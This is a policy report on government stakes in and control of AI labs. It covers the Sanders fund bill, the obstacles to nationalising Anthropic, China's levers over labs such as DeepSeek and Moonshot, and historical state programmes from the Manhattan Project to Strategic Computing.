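| Arrangement | Income | Votes and board seats | Power to block decisions |
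|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ordinary shares | 5% of any dividends | 5% of the vote, no guaranteed seat | None |
| Intel stake | Dividends and gains on 9.9% | Normally votes with the board, no seat | None, but warrants penalise a sale of the factories |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | One director | Veto over listed decisions |
| Sanders's bill | Dividends and gains on 50% | Half the votes and board representation | Can block, but cannot win a vote alone |

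Anthropic separates income from control even more sharply. It filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, with a target value of $1.4 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the company has five classes of common stock and will sell only one to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

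A 5% stake in Anthropic at the target price would be worth $70 billion but give the government almost no say in the company. Even if the government bought every share on offer, it could not choose a majority of the directors. The founders' single share carries a great deal of power but hardly any income. Buying the public shares would suit a government that wanted money from Anthropic, but negotiating a contract or passing a law would be a better way to influence its models.

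Sanders's bill tries to get both by taking half of each class of stock, which is awkward when a class consists of a single share. The American Action Forum points out in its critique that the bill would also override company bylaws on issuing new shares, so a board could not block the transfer by refusing to issue them.

### Why seizure would be difficult

The main precedent is President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take them over hours before a planned strike, and the companies' own managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had exceeded his powers, because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in labour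 disputes but decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and later courts have relied heavily on this reasoning.

The original Defense Production Act included a requisition power, which Truman's lawyers considered too slow to use and which has since lapsed. Ackerman calls the act "the lever of victory", but it no longer allows the confiscation he wants. To take ownership of an AI lab, a president would need a new statute or an owner willing to sell.

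The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, for property it seizes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the government can take almost any kind of property, including corporate stock. In the simplest case, it would pay the market price for every share, which for Anthropic would total about $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending.

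Porcaro suggests that the government might be able to take control for much less. Anthropic's share structure could conceivably let it do so by taking only the founders' share. No market sets a price for that share, so a court would have to estimate one, and the founders would argue that control of a trillion-dollar company is worth a great deal. The trust would also still elect most of the board. The government could also push down the price before buying. Courts generally ignore a fall in value that the seizure itself causes, but owners would find it much harder to prove that an earlier export order or blacklisting was part of the same plan.

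Sanders avoids the question of compensation by calling his transfer a tax, which ordinarily requires none. Congress has wide powers to tax, but few taxes take half of a company in kind. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Agriculture Department could not take part of farmers' raisin crop to support prices without paying for it. AI companies would certainly cite that case, and could also argue that a levy on shares is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. This is probably why the bill describes the levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law, and they would have a serious case.

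A government that won in court would still have to keep the staff, who could quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Those employees wanted their chief executive back and had valuable shares to protect, so they might react differently to a government purchase at a fair price. Confiscation on Ackerman's terms would remove their main financial reason to stay.

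A government that took over Anthropic would still rely largely on data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and other companies. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as showing that it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute and has $131 billion on hand. The government would take on these commitments, and if it refused to pay, it would also have to fight the cloud companies for the machines. It could copy the model weights more easily, but the copy would soon be outdated, because labs now replace their best models every few months.

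Nationalisation is still possible despite these obstacles. In a war or after a catastrophe, Congress could act in days, investors might be glad to sell, and many researchers might stay out of duty. But seizure works best when the owners and staff cooperate, and a government with their cooperation could probably get what it needs by contract.

### Who should share the wealth

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public is owed a share of the proceeds from AI because labs built their models, mostly without permission or payment, from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. He compares this shared knowledge to oil. Alaska's oil fund, which has more than $89 billion in assets, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, and Norway's is worth more than $2 trillion.

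The data argument is a good reason for some payment, but it gives little help in deciding how much to pay or who should receive it. Much of the training text came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing. The bill also covers companies that make robots or own data centres, regardless of what data they used.

The comparison with Norway also helps Sanders less than it seems to. Norway's fund invests in thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them, so that it stays an investor. Sanders's fund would hold half of every large company in one industry and would use its votes.

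The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the first annual payment would exceed $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since paying out 5% of $7 trillion would distribute $350 billion. But the fund would hold shares, and shares in fast-growing companies produce little cash. Half of Anthropic at its target price would be worth $700 billion, on which the fund would owe $35 billion a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. For some years the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments, which would lower their price and gradually reduce the public's control.

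The fund also depends heavily on splitting up the technology giants. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.3 trillion even at Anthropic's latest target valuation, so half of both is just under a sixth of $7 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from companies such as Google. Google uses the same data centres and models for search, advertising and its chatbot, so ninety days is far too short a time to separate these businesses.

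Sanders's best point is that his fund would limit taxpayers' risk. It would pay nothing for its shares, so if the AI boom collapses, taxpayers would lose only the dividends they had come to expect, whereas they lost money on General Motors. Jacobin adds that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call a public share unfair. This argument supports redistribution, but Congress could also redistribute the gains through ordinary taxes.

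### The state as owner and regulator

Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. He argues that with half the votes and equal representation on each board, the government could block decisions that hurt people. If a lab planned to release a model that its own testers thought unsafe, the public directors could object before the launch, and they would have access to internal information that outside regulators often lack. This is the strongest argument for ownership over regulation, because directors can deal with dangers that no legislator anticipated.

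It is less clear that the commissioners would use the power this way. The commission would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and the fund's own solvency, and only one of its seven members would represent expertise in AI safety. Delaying a popular model might reduce the payment every American was expecting that year. Commissioners might also answer to the president more than the bill intends, because the Supreme Court has become more willing to let presidents fire members of independent agencies. The president could then influence half the votes in the AI industry.

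Even a small stake would create a conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same concern about a regulator that is also an owner. Officials have already delayed OpenAI's models and taken Anthropic's off the market. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June, nobody could have been confident that security was the reason it treated them differently.

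The government already shares in company profits, though, because it taxes them at 21%. A 5% stake would increase that financial interest only modestly. It would increase the government's political interest more, since millions of voters might follow the share price through accounts named after the president. Altman's version, in which every leading lab gives the same share, would reduce the temptation to favour one lab, but the government could still protect all of them against start-ups and open models in which it owned nothing.

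A government can also demand a stake in exchange for good treatment. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes Trump's idea as a demand for a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. There is no public evidence of such an explicit bargain, but it is easy to suspect one because the labs depend on official goodwill.

Oversight of the government's existing stakes is thin. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave its rescue fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The current portfolio, in which the government has invested $27 billion, has none of these, according to Fortune (2026). Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, warns that a fund holding AI stock would require many hard choices, and the government would make them without the supervision it required in 2008.

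In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both large and small government stakes in AI companies. He argues that companies find out which ideas work by trying them in the market, and that public ownership would have officials pick the firms and technologies instead. This objection is weak against a passive 5% stake, which would leave those choices with the company, but much stronger against the Sanders bill. Under the bill, a start-up whose annual AI sales approached $200 million would face the loss of half its stock within months, so its founders would have good reason to stop expanding it or move it abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves, but investors could still put their money elsewhere.

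In polling that TIME put to Trump, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Voters' views on public ownership of AI companies are hard to judge from this, because someone who dislikes data centres might want the public to control the companies that build them, or might want the government to have nothing to do with them.

Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which could deliver much of what Sanders wants without making the state a shareholder. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both of Sanders's aims but, like Thierer, favours a different remedy. Shares have one advantage over a profits tax, which raises little from a company that spends everything it earns on growth, even if its owners become very rich. A passive public fund could capture some of that wealth, provided that its managers have no part in deciding which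 models the labs may release.

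## How China directs private AI companies without owning them

The Chinese government holds only small stakes in most of the country's leading AI labs, and founders control several of them. But Chinese officials have more ways to influence these companies than Washington has with OpenAI or Anthropic. They decide which AI services may be released to the public and which senior researchers may travel, and state bodies supply some of the labs' money, computing power and customers.

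### State money in private labs

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces the owners of five leading independent labs through Chinese corporate filings, as they stood on 6 August.

| Lab | Who controls it | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | Founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| StepFun | Unclear until it files a new share register | Shanghai state funds invested in January 2026, size unknown |
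| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | None listed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

None of the 18 government bodies appears on Moonshot's share register, because they all invested through funds and partnerships. The largest holder, the national pension fund, has 7.4% and presumably wants a good return. The 18 would have real power only if someone in Beijing told them to act together.

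The state's stake in DeepSeek was tiny in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) describes a July filing that implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, at which the stake was worth about 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. But under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June funding round, the national AI fund that holds the stake is the only outside investor with votes. Tencent and the other commercial investors accepted non-voting units and agreed not to sell for five years. The fund can't outvote Liang, so its vote is probably more useful for staying informed than for making decisions.

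State companies bought more in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money in a partnership that now owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. That should give China Mobile about 1.3% of the lab, worth roughly $1.2 billion at the new valuation. China Telecom also invested. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed whether the new investors can vote.

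The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that the government invested in DeepSeek to coordinate its products with the rest of the Chinese AI supply chain, and that it would be naive to see the investment only as support for a national champion. The autumn investors fit this view fairly well, since they include telecoms operators, phone makers and a chip company. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, a law paper, similarly finds that the state invests in AI companies without becoming their controlling shareholder.

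### Registration before launch

Companies in China must file a generative AI service with the internet regulator before opening it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In September and October 2026 the regulator accepted 133 new services, including three that run on phones and one designed to behave like a person. The total had reached 1,245 by the end of October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with a local office, and 955 had done so. Each app must show users which model it runs on and the filing number.

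The registry covers products, not each new version of a model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi each had a single entry, although their developers released many models in 2025. Registration therefore lets officials decide who may serve the Chinese public but gives them little control over each release. The voluntary American process under Executive Order 14409 provides for closer review of individual frontier models.

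Officials have also eased these rules when compliance threatened to slow the labs down. An early draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), this requirement would have set companies back by months. The final version, issued in July 2023, applied the controls only to answers the general public can see.

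### Computing power, state customers and party cells

Beijing is building a national system to direct computing power to users. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, in Euclera's English translation, calls for a platform to monitor and schedule computing power across the country. It also encourages government agencies to buy computing services and companies to lease capacity. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest more in data centres, according to The Cairo Review.

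Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that this control over advanced computing leads private companies to adapt their strategies to state goals before anyone tells them to. This is plausible because a lab that expects to need state-backed chips next year has good reason to please officials now. But the plan does not explain how officials should choose between labs when chips are short, so outsiders can't easily tell whether political loyalty helps a lab get chips.

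State-owned companies can also help a lab by adopting its models. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, all three state telecoms operators were offering it on their cloud platforms. R1 was free to download, so they didn't need to buy anything, but they gave DeepSeek a major route to Chinese businesses. Two of the three now own shares in DeepSeek. State firms dominate Chinese banking, energy and telecoms, so a lab that lost official favour could lose much of its home market.

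Communist Party rules call for a cell in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to support the cell's activities. There is little public evidence of what these cells do in AI labs, or that one has ever changed a model or a launch. Few of the industry's leaders are known to be Party members. Of 52 prominent people in Chinese AI on a February 2025 list that WireScreen used, only seven belonged to the Party. They were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

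### Travel, foreign buyers and exports

The controls on people are the harshest and have grown quickly. Since early 2026, some top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed permission to go abroad. Huang (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays a Bloomberg report that officials have extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The controls are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. Separate rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving China if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

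Beijing can also undo a foreign takeover. The government made Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. It then moved to restrict American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Regulators are also pressing AI companies to give up holding companies registered abroad, and StepFun dismantled its own in April.

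On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of tools that use AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, and of models trained on the state's most sensitive data.

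The draft treats foreign users very differently than the American order against Fable 5 does. The Chinese commerce ministry says that access through a website, app or API does not count as an export, even if the model contains restricted technology. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore need a licence. Open-source releases would get one automatically, almost as soon as the company applied. For a government that wants foreign customers, this rule is better designed than the American one because it controls the weights without restricting paying users.

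Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft rules appeared, and within days, by 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The final rules may be stricter. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

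### AI Plus and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

China's main AI policy mostly aims to get people and businesses to use AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation, with examples from crop breeding to elder care. To support adoption, the State Council wants more long-term state capital, government purchasing, and coordination of computing power. It also wants companies to use shares and stock options to keep talented staff, and universities to consider giving course credit for open-source work.

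The legislature adopted the Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan repeats most of AI Plus and promises stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. It also gives companies the principal role in deciding what to research and promises the leading ones more freedom to choose their technical approach. National laboratories are to lead major state research projects, but the plan does not put them in charge of the private labs.

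### Is China racing to build AGI?

The plan contains one direct reference to AGI in its chapter on algorithms, a promise of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It gives no date, budget or responsible agency for this. Planners also want feasibility studies for very large computing clusters and a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which they list under brain science. If the government expected AGI to decide its rivalry with the United States, it would probably have gone beyond feasibility studies.

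MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other fields. The corresponding phrase in Euclera's translation is "unconventional measures", which applies to chips, machine tools, basic software and other areas where China depends on foreign suppliers. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati reads the plan as a bet on self-reliance and wide adoption, with plenty of hype.

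Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors in May that this was his goal. State institutions have since put large sums into DeepSeek, so the government is helping to pay for at least one lab's attempt. The public evidence supports a race between companies, with growing state support on the Chinese side. There is much weaker evidence that Beijing is running a national programme to reach AGI first, though it could be doing so in secret.

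### The gap in compute and models

The United States has a very large lead in computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). China has plenty of electricity but is limited by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the whole national gap, since a country could spread its chips over many smaller data centres, but it suggests that a very large training run would be much harder in China.

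The gap in models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but Chinese models lead among open models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says American chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead but Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

American officials say one of these workarounds is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly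 defended it in July as a standard technique.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because Chinese labs have also published much original research on training models cheaply.

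Some support for the accusation comes from China. InternetUA relays a September report that the Chinese internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' prompts to Claude, though so far this is only a reported suspicion. Doing so would give the labs Claude's answers to real questions, which are useful for training. It would also send Chinese users' data to an American company, which is probably what worried the regulator.

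### Military use of Chinese models

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts this with the Pentagon's use of American models and the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency. Some American officials disagree. One told Reuters anonymously in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. That October, Reuters reported that about a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek.

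These reports are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models but weaker evidence that the company is helping it. Anyone can download the models, so an army contractor can install one without DeepSeek's knowledge. Evidence is missing on what the labs themselves do, such as whether their engineers adapt models for weapons or whether the military sees new models before the public does.

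The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to WireScreen. The legal definition of such a company is broad, so the listing doesn't establish that soldiers use Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese government's own documents reveal more about its intentions. Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems, and the October export draft mentions AI agents that serve national defence. Neither document includes the names of the companies or institutions that build these systems.

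Evidence about the American military is also much easier to find. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced hundreds of pages of public court records, and no Chinese lab could sue the defence ministry in the same way. The lack of evidence about Chinese labs therefore supports weaker conclusions than a similar lack would in the United States.

### How each country reads the other

Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit military use of an important technology, according to the Cairo Review. They can also point to reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and to the agency's former head joining OpenAI's board. American executives make this view more plausible when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because officials in Beijing may take the comparison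 as a sign of what the US government intends.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a more careful Chinese reading, distinguishes light regulation of ordinary business from much stronger intervention in security matters. This describes American policy in 2026 fairly accurately. Trump's June memorandum promises companies help against "malicious distillation attacks", which the paper interprets as tying labs, cloud companies and security agencies more closely together. The paper predicts that other major countries will adjust their policies in response to faster American military adoption of AI.

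Founders still control most of the leading Chinese labs, and many of the state's demands concern censorship or economic growth. Many American analysts nevertheless treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalised, and the travel controls and state shareholdings give them reasons to do so.

Each government's defensive measures can look like military preparation to the other. Beijing may keep AI researchers at home because it fears losing them to American companies, but an official in Washington may think it is assembling staff for a secret project. American officials may share threat intelligence with OpenAI only to prevent theft, but to Beijing this may look like the intelligence services moving into the lab. In September, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, a small step toward reducing the risk of such misunderstandings.

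### Would Beijing take over a lab?

The Cairo Review argues that China has less need than the United States to nationalise its labs, because it can already get most of what it wants from them. Events in 2026 support this. Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, kept researchers at home and had DeepSeek register its exports within a week, all without owning a controlling share in any of these companies.

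A takeover could also slow the labs down. None of the five companies in WireScreen's study began as state-owned, although China has several well-funded state AI laboratories. Beijing has also pushed private technology companies too hard before. In the early 2020s it cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion share sale and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion after Jack Ma, the founder of both, criticised regulators. When AI companies began to produce strategically useful technology, officials gave them more freedom, according to War on the Rocks.

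The argument that a takeover would drive away researchers is less convincing. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft in 2023, but DeepSeek's best researchers already can't freely leave for a foreign lab. They could still move to another Chinese company or put in less effort. Bloomberg suggests that the travel controls may push ambitious young researchers to leave China before the rules apply to them. Beijing has evidently accepted some of that loss, so fear of losing talent may not restrain it much in a crisis.

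The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures, which differ somewhat from the likely American triggers:

- A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or large-scale social unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power and models.
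- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- The government loses control of computing power because labs rely on foreign data centres or foreign investors.

The fourth condition came closest to being met in 2026, when Mythos alarmed Beijing and Chinese companies set out to build their own versions. The government responded with travel restrictions and export rules but left the labs privately owned, as one would expect from the Cairo Review's argument. Officials seem less worried about computing abroad, since the October draft would make it easy for Chinese companies to run their own data centres overseas.

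Even if one of the conditions were met, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory government access to models and direct instructions to managers, according to the Cairo Review. DeepSeek could then use most of its computing power for state projects while Liang still owned most of its shares. Foreign governments would struggle to detect such a change because it would not appear in the share registers that WireScreen and others rely on.

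## Earlier state-led programmes: the atomic bomb, the AI projects of the 1980s and the human genome

Neither the United States nor China has built its best AI models in a state programme, so evidence about how such a programme might perform has to come from earlier projects. Writers on AI often cite the four below. Governments paid for all four, and companies were involved in each, as contractors, as rivals or by lending staff.

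| Programme | Years | Public cost | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | An atomic bomb | A successful test in July 1945 and two bombs dropped on Japan in August |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–93 | About $400 million | Computers that reason by logic | Working machines that few customers wanted |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Intelligent machines for the armed forces | Missed its main goal but left useful technology |
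| Human Genome Project (international) | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | The sequence of human DNA | Finished two years early |

### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 physicists began warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942, and in September the army put General Leslie Groves in charge.

Most of the work was building factories. A bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody had made more than traces of either. According to figures on Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 63% of the money spent by the end of 1945 went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21% to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Groves didn't know which way of making the material would work, so he paid for three methods of enriching uranium and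 for plutonium production at the same time, a risk no company would have taken on a product with one possible customer.

Companies nevertheless ran the plants. Groves recruited Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, Chrysler and dozens of others, partly by appealing to their executives' patriotism, according to the Nuclear Museum. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a US Energy Department history, describes the terms on which the chemical company DuPont designed, built and operated Hanford. DuPont's engineers thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor. The company had also been called a merchant of death after the First World War and did not want to profit from the Second, so it agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government got all the patents and covered DuPont against any losses or liability. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the University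 of Chicago scientists who had developed the process had to accept a subordinate role.

The state could offer DuPont unlimited money and protection from lawsuits, but it could not keep the company at Hanford after the war. DuPont left in 1946, although the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. It returned to weapons work in 1950, when it agreed to build new reactors in South Carolina. It again took full responsibility for the plant, but this time it had a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was important.

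The Manhattan Project went far over budget and had almost no oversight. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, and the final cost was roughly fifteen times that. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies got enough information out of Los Alamos that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium design.

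### The monopoly of 1946

After the war, the U.S. Congress made the state's control permanent. Its *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the only legal owner of any plant able to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, including any that private laboratories made in their own research, though it had to compensate them. Scientists outside government could borrow small amounts. The act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making this material or for atomic weapons.

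The law was a form of nationalisation, and it was easy because the government had paid for the industry and already owned nearly all of it. Very little private property had to be taken. A similar law for AI would have to transfer OpenAI and Anthropic to the government, and investors value the two companies at more than $2 trillion together.

The monopoly suited the weapons programme but held back civilian nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that some electricity companies were keen to try nuclear power but could not get the technical information they needed. Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, mainly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had also been a reason for creating the monopoly eight years earlier.

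Both secrecy and cost discouraged companies from building reactors. Even after 1954, most electricity companies held back because reactors were expensive and unlikely to make a quick profit. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, and three of them wanted government help.

The 1954 law also required the commission to promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, while it continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock consider these jobs incompatible. When a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, the commission granted a permit despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. In 1974 Congress passed a law giving safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that both owned and regulated an AI lab would have the same conflict.

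### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build a new type of computer that would use logic to reason. Computers at the time followed step-by-step instructions. With the new machines, a programmer would supply facts and rules, and the computer would work out what followed from them. If it was told that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, it would conclude that Socrates is mortal. Planners hoped that, with enough facts and speed, such a machine could translate languages, diagnose diseases and hold a conversation.

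ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, did the research with engineers lent by competing companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is small compared with the other programmes here.

ICOT bet correctly that computers would get faster by using many processors at once, which is how AI labs now train their models. It also bet that intelligence would come from logical rules, written in Prolog and related languages and run on special hardware. This second bet failed partly because people had to write the rules by hand and could never write enough of them to cover ordinary life. Cheap general-purpose chips also improved so quickly that special hardware soon lost its advantage, and most programmers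 used other languages.

By 1992, when the project was due to end, the engineers had built working parallel machines and some demonstration programs, but hardly any products. According to a New York Times report from that June, reproduced by San José State University, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

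Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, judges the project much more favourably. He thinks the most valuable part was the planning, in which officials brought together Japan's leading experts, collected the best ideas from abroad, built a consensus and passed the result to industry. Competing companies find this hard to do, and it probably did spread knowledge. But a consensus can also lead a whole country to make the same mistake. If Fujitsu and NEC had each pursued machine intelligence in its own way, one of them might have dropped logic programming by 1986, when customers weren't buying, whereas ICOT had a ten-year plan and no customers to lose.

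The Japanese announcement alarmed American officials. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA had no laboratory of its own and gave contracts to universities and companies. Its planners tried to advance hardware, software and applications together. Faster chips and parallel computers would support better vision, speech and reasoning software, which would support three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic co-pilot for the air force and a system to help the navy manage battles.

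Each layer of the scheme had to be ready in time for the one above it, and several weren't. The army's vehicle could follow a road slowly, but shadows and changes in the light made its camera-based vision unreliable. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following hand-written rules, worked on narrow problems but failed outside them. In the late 1980s Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding sharply and moved the programme towards fast parallel computers.

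DARPA had an advantage over ICOT because it had spread its money across many groups and could drop the ones that failed. Some of the others turned out well. DART, a logistics planning tool that grew out of DARPA's AI work, helped the army move supplies in the Gulf War of 1991, and agency officials later claimed that its savings had repaid thirty years of AI research. Strategic Computing also helped pay for research at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 a small neural network steered a van along a road. Neural networks, which learn from examples and need no hand-written rules, were a minor item in the budget, but today's frontier models are all neural networks.

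Both governments could fund work that was unlikely to make a profit for ten years, which few companies would do. But the governments were worse than companies at noticing what customers would use. Officials also knew no better than anyone else which approach would lead to machine intelligence, and they had to choose one early enough to write it into a plan.

### The human genome and Celera

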